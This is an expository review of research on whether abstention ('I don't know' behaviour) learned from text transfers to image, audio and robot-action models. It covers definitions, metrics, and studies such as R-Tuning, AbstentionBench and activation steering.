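# Does Abstention Learned in Text Transfer to Images, Audio and Actions?

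## What abstention is and what its transfer would mean

In research on language models, abstention means withholding an answer or action because the model lacks the knowledge or evidence to get it right. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" to a question about an obscure mayor abstains. So does a household robot that stays put when someone asks for a cup that is not in the room. Language models often produce a fluent guess instead, so researchers have trained them on text examples in which "I don't know" is the right reply. Many language models now also take in pictures and sound, and some steer robots. It is an open question whether abstention learned in text carries over to those inputs and outputs. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, listed vision and vision-language systems under future work.

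### Not knowing and not being willing

Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly as any refusal to answer, and they give three kinds of reason for it: the query is ambiguous or unanswerable, the model does not know the answer, or answering would violate human values such as safety and privacy. A narrower definition works better for the transfer question. Under it, abstention means declining for either of the first two reasons, and declining because a request is harmful is called safety refusal.

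Abstaining for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request, though a model may word the two in nearly the same way. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses two prompts side by side, one asking who wrote a novel that does not exist and the other asking for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. A model could probably write the tutorial quite well, but the question about the novel has no answer. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for images, where harm triggers a safety refusal and insufficient evidence triggers abstention. According to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the two overlap inside the model but remain distinguishable. An experiment in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests therefore does not,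 on its face, test whether the model recognizes what it doesn't know.

### What can be missing

A model should abstain in four situations. In a knowledge gap, the question is clear and has an answer, but the model never learned it. In an evidence gap, the text, picture, recording or scene lacks the information needed to answer the question. In a false premise case, the request assumes something untrue. In the fourth, nobody could carry out the instruction, however much they knew. The drink, monitor and keyboard examples in the table come from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instructions that a robot should not carry out.

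| | Text | Picture | Sound | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | "Who was mayor of our village in 1931?" The archive has the name; the model doesn't. | A sharp photo of a parish church: "Who was the architect?" | A clean recording of birdsong: "Which species is it?" | "Hand me the spokeshave." It lies on the bench, but the model never learned the word. |
| Evidence gap | A leaflet gives a bus route but no times: "When does the last bus leave?" | A car seen from the side: "What is its number plate?" | A lorry drowns out part of a voicemail: "What number did she leave?" | "Hand me my favourite drink." Several drinks stand on the table. |
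| False premise | "Why did Einstein win a second Nobel Prize?" | A photo of a cat: "What breed is the dog?" | A recording of one speaker: "What does the other man reply?" | "Turn off the monitor." It is already off. |
| Cannot be carried out | "Translate this into French without changing a word." | "List the shop signs in this photo without naming any." | "Write out this hour-long talk in full, in ten words." | "Put the keyboard inside the cup." |

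Some cases fit more than one of these rows. A request for a rubber duck that isn't there could count as an evidence gap or a false premise, and Yeke and colleagues put it in a separate category, "missing referent". Itai and colleagues use the nonexistent novel as an example of missing knowledge, though strictly it is a false premise, since the novel has no author to know.

A more reliable difference is that a knowledge gap depends on the model, while the other three depend on the input. An annotator can label the number-plate question unanswerable once, and the label holds for every model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) does roughly this for its picture and document questions. It counts an item as answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and as unanswerable otherwise, including when several answers are equally defensible.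 The question about the mayor can't be labelled this way, because some models have learned the name and others haven't. This is why R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on data that marks which questions that model can and cannot answer, has to test the model first.

### One backbone, several inputs

A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures and text and produces text. Most have three parts, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in a family of openly available models. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A small two-layer network, the projector, compresses each two-by-two block of these into one vector of the same length as the vectors that represent pieces of words. The backbone, an ordinary language model, then processes the picture and word vectors in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the preceding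 Qwen generation, an image patch enters "like the embedding of any other token". Omni-modal models, which also accept sound, follow the same pattern, and *OmniSIFT* (2026) describes an encoder and a projector for each kind of input, all feeding one backbone.

In symbols, let $Z_v$ be the projected picture vectors, $Z_a$ the projected sound vectors and $X$ the word vectors. The backbone, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible reply $y$:

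$$p_\theta(y \mid Z_v, Z_a, X)$$

Training on text alone uses only $X$. It never runs the encoders or projectors, so it leaves them unchanged and only changes $\theta$ to some new $\theta'$. The model also uses $\theta'$ to process photographs. If the new weights make "I don't know" more likely after a text that lacks the answer, they may well do so after a picture that lacks it. The usual order of training strengthens this architectural case for transfer. The Qwen team first trained the projector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and the backbone frozen, so the projector had to produce vectors that an existing language model could already use. For sound, *OmniVinci* (2025) reports a similar first stage, in which the audio encoder and projector adapt while the language model stays fixed. Both projects then train all these parts jointly.

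Shared weights make transfer possible but do not guarantee it. The text-trained habit will apply to a photograph only if the missing number plate puts the backbone into a state similar to the one produced by the bus leaflet with no times, and nothing in the design ensures this. Experiments on reasoning, a different skill, have had mixed results. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), further training on text alone raised a 7-billion-parameter omni-modal model's average over nine audio-visual reasoning scores from 39.8 to 49.4. *X-Reasoner* (2025) reports similar gains on image benchmarks. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025), however, models learned tasks in text by imitating worked examples and were then given the same tasks as images, and accuracy differed between the two by more than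 94 points in the worst case. Text-only training also worsened the perception of Cheng and colleagues' model, and a model with worse perception should abstain more often but is less able to tell when to do so.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes pictures and an instruction and produces robot movements. Many start from a trained VLM and extend it to an output that, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), "its pretraining never covered". Early VLAs cut movements into discrete steps and predicted them as extra tokens in the language model's sequence. More recent ones pass the backbone's features to a separate generator of continuous motion, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) recounts. In the influential π0 design, this generator is a smaller network that starts from random noise and refines it into a short run of movements. Its weights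 take no part in text training, yet it has to turn the backbone's representation of "I don't know" into movement or stillness.

### Detect, decide, express

Three things must go right before a model abstains. Something in its internal state has to register the gap (detect). That signal has to outweigh the strong pull towards answering (decide). And the decision has to come out in a form that the available output can carry (express). The chance of abstaining when there is a gap is then a product:

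$$P(\text{abstain}) = P(\text{detect}) \times P(\text{decide} \mid \text{detect}) \times P(\text{express} \mid \text{decide})$$

Made-up values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 multiply to about 0.4. Poor perception combined with perfect willingness to abstain could produce the same 40 percent, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

Text training probably affects the three steps unequally. Detecting that a plate is out of frame depends heavily on the encoder and the projector, which text training does not change. The decision to abstain plausibly happens in the backbone, which text training does change. A VLM already replies in words, so it needs no new way to express abstention, but a VLA may have to learn one from scratch. These claims are inferred from the architecture, though one result fits them. Madhusudhan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial VLM, unanswerable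 picture questions from science and engineering. It abstained on 1.2 percent of them under ordinary instructions and on 41.7 percent when the prompt stated consequences for wrong answers, while its accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only one point. A prompt cannot improve an encoder, so the model must already have been detecting some unanswerable questions without deciding to abstain.

The difficulty of expressing abstention is clearest in robots. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, trace it to how policies are usually trained. Every training input is paired with a demonstrated movement, each demonstration begins with a task and ends when the task is complete, and some data pipelines delete the moments when the robot stands still. A policy trained on such data outputs a sequence of movements for every input and has no output that means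 "I don't know". The team gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, for 200 episodes each, and the robot started moving in every episode. Five of the six policies completed a task nobody had requested, in 30.5 to 94 percent of episodes. Adding "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of them.

Abstaining by holding still is also harder than abstaining in text, because a robot arm has to keep producing near-zero motion for the whole episode, while a chatbot only has to write one short sentence. When Jang and colleagues trained a policy to hold still, small residual motions added up over 300 steps, and in many episodes the arm drifted five centimetres or more. An observer also can't tell whether a motionless robot has declined, finished or crashed. Designers can add an explicit action for abstaining. *VLN-NF* (2026) gives a navigating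 agent a "not found" action for targets that aren't where the instruction places them, but adding the action alone can make the agent give up too early. Systems like those Yeke and colleagues test avoid the problem, because a VLM writes a plan in words before anything moves and can decline in a sentence.

### Counting abstentions

Take a test of 100 questions, 60 answerable and 40 not, and three imaginary models. One is selective, one always answers, one always declines.

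| | Selective | Always answers | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable (60): right / wrong / declined | 45 / 6 / 9 | 48 / 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 60 |
| Unanswerable (40): answered / declined | 12 / 28 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 40 |
| Abstention recall | 28/40 = 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Over-abstention rate | 9/60 = 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Coverage | 63/100 = 63% | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answered items | 45/63 = 71% | 48% | undefined |

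Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable items on which the model abstains. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable items on which it abstains. Coverage is the share of all items that it answers, and accuracy on answered items is the share of those answers that are right.

The last column shows why recall alone is not a reliable measure, since a model that declines every question scores 100 percent. Madhusudhan and colleagues include such a dummy model among their baselines. They also had an open VLM abstain whenever its highest token probability fell below a threshold, and at the best-scoring threshold it, too, declined every question. Declining at random is no better, because it raises recall and over-abstention by the same amount. The gap between the two rates is more informative. For the selective model, recall is 70 percent and over-abstention is 15 percent.

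The usual over-abstention rate can mislead because it counts every answerable question the model declined. Strictly, over-abstention means declining a question the model could have answered correctly. Suppose the selective model would have got only three of its nine declined answerable questions right, which is consistent with the 48 right answers of the model that abstains less. The other six would be gaps in its knowledge, and declining them would be sensible, yet the usual rate counts all nine as errors. Recall can also mislead because it has more than one formula. Itai and colleagues compute it as above. Wen and colleagues add wrong answers on answerable questions to the denominator, on the view that the model should have abstained there too, which lowers the selective model's recall from 70 percent to 61 percent (28/46).

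A single score can combine the columns. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022), an early study of abstention on questions about images, proposed a score that penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. In its simplest form, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention earns nothing. The selective model then gets 27, the model that always declines gets 0, and the model that always answers gets −4.

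Many studies measure calibration or AUROC rather than abstention itself. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. AUROC is the chance that a score, such as the model's confidence, ranks a random positive case (say, a correct answer) above a random negative one; 50 percent is guessing. Both describe a signal that could support abstention, but they don't show that the model abstains, since it can accurately report 20 percent confidence and answer anyway. To turn a score into abstention, someone has to set a threshold for answering, and a strict threshold can leave most questions unanswered. The best visual question answering models that Whitehead and colleagues tested were right more than 71 percent of the time, but they could answer fewer than 8 percent of the questions when their output probabilities were used to keep errors to 1 percent.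 In one comparison, a separate selector that estimated whether each answer was correct raised the share of questions answered from 6.8 to 16.3 percent.

### Three grades of evidence

The most direct test of transfer trains a model to abstain using text alone, then compares its behaviour on pictures, recordings or robot tasks before and after. Cheng and colleagues use this design for reasoning. Using it for abstention requires reporting over-abstention on the new input alongside recall, because a model that simply abstains more often can also score higher on recall. A control model should receive the same amount of text training without the abstention examples. Even if abstention still improves relative to the control, the model may have seen unanswerable questions about pictures in its earlier training, in which case the text training may have restored a behaviour the model had already learned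 for pictures instead of transferring a new one.

Weaker evidence comes from training a model in one modality and testing it under new conditions in that same modality. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a robot policy three times, replacing about 15 percent of its instructions with empty, neutral or random strings and training it to hold still in response. Given such strings, the three resulting policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes. When the instruction named an object absent from the scene, they started moving every time and completed some task in 66 to 70 percent of episodes, compared with 63.5 percent for an otherwise identical policy without this training. They had learned to recognize empty instructions, but not impossible ones. The experiment included no text-only training, so it can't settle whether text abstention transfers to robots. It does give some reason for doubt, because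 abstention that doesn't spread from empty instructions to impossible ones in the same kitchen seems less likely to spread from text to robots.

The weakest and most common grade of evidence comes from testing existing models without first training them to abstain. Madhusudhan and colleagues do this for pictures and documents, and Yeke and colleagues do it for robot planners. The best planner model that Yeke and colleagues report without special prompting abstained on 39 percent of 6,069 instructions. These results measure how often current systems abstain, but they provide little evidence about transfer, because outsiders seldom know what abstention examples a commercial model was trained on, in text or in any other form. A low score may mean that abstention training in text did not transfer, or that the model had hardly any such training. All 6,069 instructions in the robot benchmark also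 call for abstention, so a planner that declined every request would score 100 percent.

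## The view that abstention is one general skill

If abstention is one general skill, a model that has learned it from written questions already has most of what it needs to abstain on questions that come with a photograph. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) stated this view most clearly in *R-Tuning*. They fine-tuned language models to report uncertainty and tested them on questions from outside the training data. They concluded that refusal, their word for abstention, is "a meta-skill that could be generalized to other tasks". They also described it as "not dependent on a specific task" and expected models to learn it better when trained on more tasks.

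Their case starts from an explanation of why models guess. A language model learns nearly all its facts in pre-training, and the instruction tuning that follows mostly teaches it what an answer should look like. Ordinary instruction tuning pairs every question with the correct answer, even when the model never learned the relevant fact, so it trains the model to produce something that looks like an answer whether or not it has the fact. Because this explanation doesn't depend on the subject of the question, one solution could work for all subjects. The model would learn, once, to check some internal sign of whether it has the fact and to report the result. A supporter can extend the argument to images, which pass through the same backbone, but Zhang and colleagues did not go that far.

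### How R-Tuning works

The researchers first test what the pre-trained model knows by asking it each training question once and comparing its reply with the correct answer. Questions it answers correctly go into a "certain" set, $D_1$, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set, $D_0$. The researchers then write a training text for each question, made up of the question, the correct answer, a fixed query asking whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" (for $D_1$) or "I am unsure" (for $D_0$).

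One of the paper's questions asks what field the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in. If the pre-trained model replies "music", the question goes into $D_0$, and the model trains on "Physics", the query and "I am unsure". If the model correctly places the airline Lion Air's headquarters in Jakarta, it trains on "Jakarta", the query and "I am sure". Keeping the correct answer in both cases is a little odd, since in the first the model learns a fact and learns to express doubt about it at the same time, but dropping the answer would waste good training data.

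The fine-tuning is ordinary next-token prediction (a token is a word or piece of a word), except that the loss covers only the answer and the statement of sureness. With $R$ for the positions of those tokens and $t_i$ for the token at position $i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

At test time the model first gives an answer and then completes the sentence "I am ...". Its confidence value combines the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure". The standard version therefore doesn't withhold answers by itself. A variant, R-Tuning-R, does abstain in the strict sense, because its training texts replace the answers in $D_0$ with phrases such as "The answer is unknown."

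Another variant, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without an answer key. The researchers ask the model each question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and compute the entropy of the replies:

$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q)$$

Here $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the share of the ten replies to question $q$ that give answer $a_j$. Ten identical replies have an entropy of 0. Five "music", three "physics" and two "chemistry" replies have an entropy of about 1.03, and ten different replies have an entropy of about 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy becomes the uncertain set. The method can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in all ten replies, because their entropy is also 0 and the question goes into the certain set.

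### The 2023 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tuned three small models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained on half the subject areas of a single dataset, either ParaRel (short factual questions) or MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and kept the other half for testing. In another, they trained on a mix of five datasets: ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA (questions over several passages), and WiCE and FEVER (judging whether evidence supports a claim). They also tested on HaluEval, a dataset of 10,000 questions not used in training.

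The main measure, average precision, ranks all answers by confidence, takes the share of answers that are right down to each right answer, and averages those shares. Suppose a model gives three right answers and one wrong one. If the wrong answer ranks third, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, which average 0.92. If it ranks first, the average drops to 0.64. Because the score evaluates confidence, it is closer to a measure of calibration than of abstention, and it also rises when the model gets more answers right. Each cell below gives R-Tuning first and ordinary tuning second, in percent.

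| Unseen test | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
| MMLU, new subject areas | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |
| HaluEval, after five datasets | 73.85 / 72.11 | 77.17 / 76.22 | 80.36 / 75.73 |

R-Tuning leads in seven of the nine cells, but some of those leads are weaker than they look. It leads by 13 points with LLaMA-13B on ParaRel more because ordinary tuning got worse with model size (from 78.08 to 64.12) than because R-Tuning got better (from 74.61 to 77.30). HaluEval also resembles HotpotQA, one of the training sets. Questions in both come with a passage, and the paper's example from each asks for a comparison. Training on a mixture of tasks also didn't help everywhere. On the test sets of the five training datasets, R-Tuning lost to ordinary tuning in 6 of 15 comparisons,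 by almost ten points for LLaMA-7B on MMLU. R-Tuning-U did better than the original method in 8 of 12 comparisons, including all six on ParaRel.

Stronger support comes from a test that does measure abstention. Zhang and colleagues gave the tuned models unanswerable questions, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long an invented creature lives. R-Tuned LLaMA-13B declined 96 to 98 percent of the questions in three collections. The ordinarily tuned model declined 2 to 12 percent, although its prompt allowed it to decline. R-Tuning sorts its training questions by whether the model knows the answer, so abstention learned from knowledge gaps extended to false premises, which a single skill would explain well. However, the collections contained only unanswerable questions, so the test could not show whether the model also declines questions it should answer.

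Figures for R-Tuning-R allow a check for that. On ParaRel's new subject areas, the tuned LLaMA-13B answered 30 percent of the questions and got 76 percent of those right. Before tuning, the model got 34 percent of all the questions right, and 69 percent of the ones that the tuned model answered. These figures imply that the tuned model declined about 86 percent of the questions it used to get wrong and about 40 percent of those it used to get right. It over-abstained a lot, but the 46-point gap shows that it was selective on subjects absent from the training data.

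All nine datasets in the paper are text, so the "other tasks" in the meta-skill claim are also text tasks. Most of them ask for a short answer or a choice among options.

### Does the model consult its knowledge or the question?

An R-Tuned model could abstain correctly based on the type of question rather than on its own knowledge. It might learn, for example, that "I am unsure" usually follows questions about the birthplaces of obscure people. A habit tied to the wording of trivia questions would not transfer to a blurred photograph.

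In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built an "I don't know" (Idk) dataset for the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. The model answered each question ten times, and they counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. For every other question, the target reply was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. After fine-tuning, the model declined 84 percent of the unknown test questions and 43 percent of the known ones, close to the rates for R-Tuning-R.

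The team then repeated the fine-tuning with labels that recorded what other models knew. With Baichuan2-7B's labels, Llama's over-abstention rate rose from 43 to 81 percent. If Llama had been judging only by the type of question, another model's labels should have worked nearly as well, so the result suggests that it was drawing partly on its own knowledge. The comparison is confounded, though, because the other models' datasets contained more "I don't know" replies, and that alone makes a model decline more often.

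Cheng, Sun and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carried over to Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. When prompted to admit ignorance, the untuned model declined 54 percent of unknown questions on TriviaQA and 55 percent on Natural Questions. Fine-tuning on TriviaQA raised these rates by 30 and 16 percentage points respectively, so about half of the gain transferred to a different set of factual questions. The model also answered fewer Natural Questions correctly, down from 20 to 16 percent. Questions about invented entities revealed little about transfer, because the model already declined 92 percent of them with the prompt alone.

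Training on preferred and rejected replies reduced the over-abstention. The model then correctly answered 39 percent of the TriviaQA questions, up from 29 percent, but it declined only 70 percent of the unknown ones.

### From mathematics to facts

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether abstention transfers from competition mathematics to general facts, a larger shift than between two sets of trivia questions. They used reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward for solving them. If every training problem has a solution, the model can earn the reward by guessing but never by saying "I don't know". After such training, their models almost never declined to answer.

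Their remedy was Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), a dataset of competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini model had edited to make them unanswerable. One problem is to find which number was erased from a row of consecutive numbers on a blackboard, given the average of the rest. The edit removes the statement that the row begins with 1. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with SUM data worked out that both the first number and the length of the row were unknown, and replied "I don't know". Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged about 87 percent correct.

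The researchers replaced 10 percent of the training problems with SUM problems, on which they rewarded only the answer "I don't know". They tested the models on SelfAware, which includes factual questions without a known answer, such as where all the aliens are. Qwen2.5-7B declined 1 percent of these questions after standard training and 94 percent after training with SUM. Its instruction-tuned version went from 9 to 99 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1 to 70 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics rose only from 16 to 35 percent, and it hardly learned to decline unanswerable mathematics problems either.

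Abstention trained on mathematics carried over to factual questions, in that recall rose steeply. But the results don't show whether the models became selective about facts, because Shi and colleagues tested only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions and not its 2,337 answerable ones. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything other than mathematics would score just as well. That possibility is hard to dismiss because Qwen2.5-7B declined 94 percent of the unanswerable factual questions but only 73 percent of the unanswerable mathematics problems of the kind it had trained on, though the factual ones may simply be easier to spot. Within mathematics the model stayed selective, since its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell only from 90 to 88 percent, although it fell from 55 to 47 percent on a small set of harder competition problems.

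### When documents come with the question

The experiments so far mainly varied the kind of question between training and test. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead applied R-Tuning to Qwen2.5-7B and then added retrieved documents to the test prompts, as a chatbot with a search engine would. The table shows how often the model declined to answer before and after R-Tuning. "Known" questions are those it could usually answer from memory.

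| Documents in the prompt | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 10.5% | 4.4% → 21.8% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% → 67.8% | 25.7% → 65.1% |
| One helpful, nine irrelevant | 0% → 6.6% | 0% → 21.2% |

With ten irrelevant documents, the R-Tuned model abstained far more than before, but its abstentions no longer depended on what it knew. It declined about two thirds of the questions whether or not it knew the answer. With one helpful document, it still declined a fifth of the unknown questions, although the document contained the answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that R-Tuned models rely on their internal knowledge and neglect useful documents.

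When the researchers put irrelevant documents into the training prompts as well, the model again declined unknown questions more often than known ones, at 54 percent versus 27 percent in the same test. However, this version made even less use of helpful documents than the R-Tuned one.

This may be the R-Tuning result that is most informative about transfer, because a photograph is more like a retrieved document than a bare trivia question. Photographs and retrieved documents both add material to the prompt that may or may not contain the answer. If ten irrelevant paragraphs are enough to disconnect a model's abstention from what it knows, an uninformative photograph might do the same, though the experiment didn't test this.

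### AbstentionBench

If abstention is a single skill, models should also show some consistency across kinds of question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models for this, using 20 text datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained. This judge agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

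Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of famously unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. No model was best throughout, and size hardly mattered. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. In Tülu 3, a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the early stages of instruction tuning raised recall in most groups of questions but lowered it sharply for questions with missing context. This is some evidence against the one-skill view, because if abstention were one skill, recall should rise or fall together across the groups.

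Training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, in a comparison of two reasoning models with the models they came from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where the same training had improved accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of the models reason for longer, its accuracy rose further, while abstention stayed level or fell. These results might offer some support for the general-skill view, since training on reasoning problems lowered abstention well outside reasoning problems. However, the training could just as well have lowered a general readiness to abstain, which is different from the ability to tell when abstaining is right.

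### The reply, and the results of 2026

People who hold this view can reasonably reply that AbstentionBench's uneven scores reflect narrow training, and that a model trained on enough kinds of unanswerable question would generalize to the rest. The benchmark mostly tested off-the-shelf models, and nobody had trained them to abstain across all six groups. Zhang and colleagues predicted that the skill would emerge from variety, and Kirichenko and colleagues themselves recommend training data that covers different types of uncertainty. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how single training examples affect abstention, lists poor generalization across domains among the known limits of instruction tuning.

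In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) come closest to testing the reply. They first tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 examples from parts of AbstentionBench, covering mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension, ethics and several other fields. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the SUM data. The model gained one point for a correct answer and lost one for declining an answerable question. On an unanswerable question, it gained 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also explained correctly what was missing.

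| | Recall before → after | Over-abstention before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Test set built from the same sources | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA (unseen) | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% |
| SelfAware (unseen) | 82.3% → 91.4% | not measured |

The model did improve on unseen data. The gain on Abstain-QA was real, since over-abstention barely rose, but it was small. The gap between recall and over-abstention widened by less than 9 points there, compared with 57 on the matched test. On SelfAware, recall was already 82 percent before training, which left little room for improvement. Some of the gain on the matched test was also possible without training. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's recall from 9.4 to 59.2 percent. Varied training therefore helped mainly on the kinds of question it contained. Liang and colleagues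 used only one small model, and a larger one trained on more kinds of question might do better.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, obtained more encouraging results with less variety. They trained on mathematics alone and did not mark any problem as unanswerable. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention earned $c$ (between 0 and 1) and a wrong answer earned 0, so the model had to discover for itself which problems were too hard. Maximizing that reward directly could go badly wrong, and in one run the model ended up abstaining on every problem. The team therefore maximized

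$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the chance of a correct answer and $p_E$ the chance of an error. The first logarithm falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, which keeps the model from giving up altogether. One model learned five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent of attempts and cost 3.1 points of success.

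Arora and colleagues then ran this model on AbstentionBench. Its average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that were justified, was 0.472 at a low caution setting and 0.677 at the highest. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. The model had learned to abstain on problems that were too hard for it, and this carried over to questions without an answer in history, medicine and other fields, as a general skill would predict. Arora and colleagues claim only "hints of generalization", and the scores are hard to interpret. A model that always abstains gets an F1 of 0.667 on a test that is half unanswerable. The two caution settings are also different prompts for the same trained model, so the difference between their scores shows that the prompt still worked outside mathematics but doesn't measure how much the training added.

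*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, separates the two possibilities that F1 mixes. It has 1,000 questions, some answerable and some not, and the models tested include two that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, under the name Trust-Align. Fine-tuning raised the larger one's recall from 57.0 to 89.7 percent, but the model attempted only 42.7 percent of the answerable questions, while the untuned original attempted at least 78.7 percent. Recall minus over-abstention was 32 points after fine-tuning and at least 35 before it. If the model had learned to skip what it didn't know, its accuracy on the questions it attempted should have risen, but it was 57.4 percent, against 60.5 percent for the original. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves models "along the trade-off rather than beyond it".

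Models' internal activations also provide evidence for this view. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a component common to three kinds of unanswerable question: missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises. For each kind $k$, they averaged a model's activations over unanswerable prompts and subtracted the average over answerable ones to get a direction $\Delta_k$. They scaled these directions to equal length, written $\hat\Delta_k$, and computed the unit vector $v$ that best lines up with all three by maximizing $\sum_k (v \cdot \hat\Delta_k)^2$. Such a vector exists even when the directions are unrelated, so finding one does not show that they share a component. To test for that, they steered the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it wrote its reply.

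In models from three families, steering along this one direction produced abstention on 78 to 100 percent of questions from the three source datasets and on 88 to 93 percent of questions from TriviaQA, which was not used to find the direction. All of these questions were answerable, and the models did not abstain on them without steering. A shared component therefore exists, at least in text, and it can make a model abstain on a new kind of question. The three separate directions also had different effects. Applying them one at a time to the same question about a passage produced replies that variously cited missing information, vagueness and a trick question.

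This is the best mechanistic evidence for a general skill, but it covers only the decision to abstain, not the ability to detect when an answer is missing. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama model replied that there was no record of such a person. The answer is Cleopatra, so there was no gap to detect, but steering made the model abstain and give a false reason. If text training mainly strengthens this shared component, a VLM could decline more questions about photographs without getting better at telling which photographs lack the answer.

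## The view that each source of uncertainty needs its own training

On this view, a model can have several different reasons to answer "I don't know", and it has to learn to detect each one separately. For example, a model asked when a church in a photo was built may not have learned the date, or a parked van may hide the date carved over the church door. The model should abstain in both cases, but they could produce quite different representations in the backbone, so training on one might help little with the other.

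The argument starts from R-Tuning's labels, which record whether the model can answer a written question. If the question shows a photo of a church instead of naming it, the same model may fail to answer. The label "I am sure" then doesn't fit the version with the photo, and a model that relies on it will guess.

### Knowledge by name and by image

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues documented such failures in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024). They showed several VLMs pictures of famous people, landmarks, paintings and logos, and kept only the subjects that each model could name. They then asked each factual question in two versions, one with the subject's name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and one with the picture ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"). LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open VLM, got 45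 percent right with the name and 28 percent with the picture, although it had recognized every subject. A larger LLaVA model scored 12 points lower with the picture than with the name, and Qwen2-VL scored 4 points lower.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that the models recognize the subject too late. To test this, they ran LLaVA on two photos and, at a chosen layer, replaced the first photo's vectors with the second's. When they did this in the early layers, the model named the second subject. From about layer 20 onwards it named the first, so the subject's identity had already passed from the photo's vectors to those of the question. The network has 32 layers, so little more than a third remain for looking up a fact about the subject, such as the name of a spouse. This explanation fits a common mistake, in which the model is asked for somebody's spouse and names the person in the photo instead.

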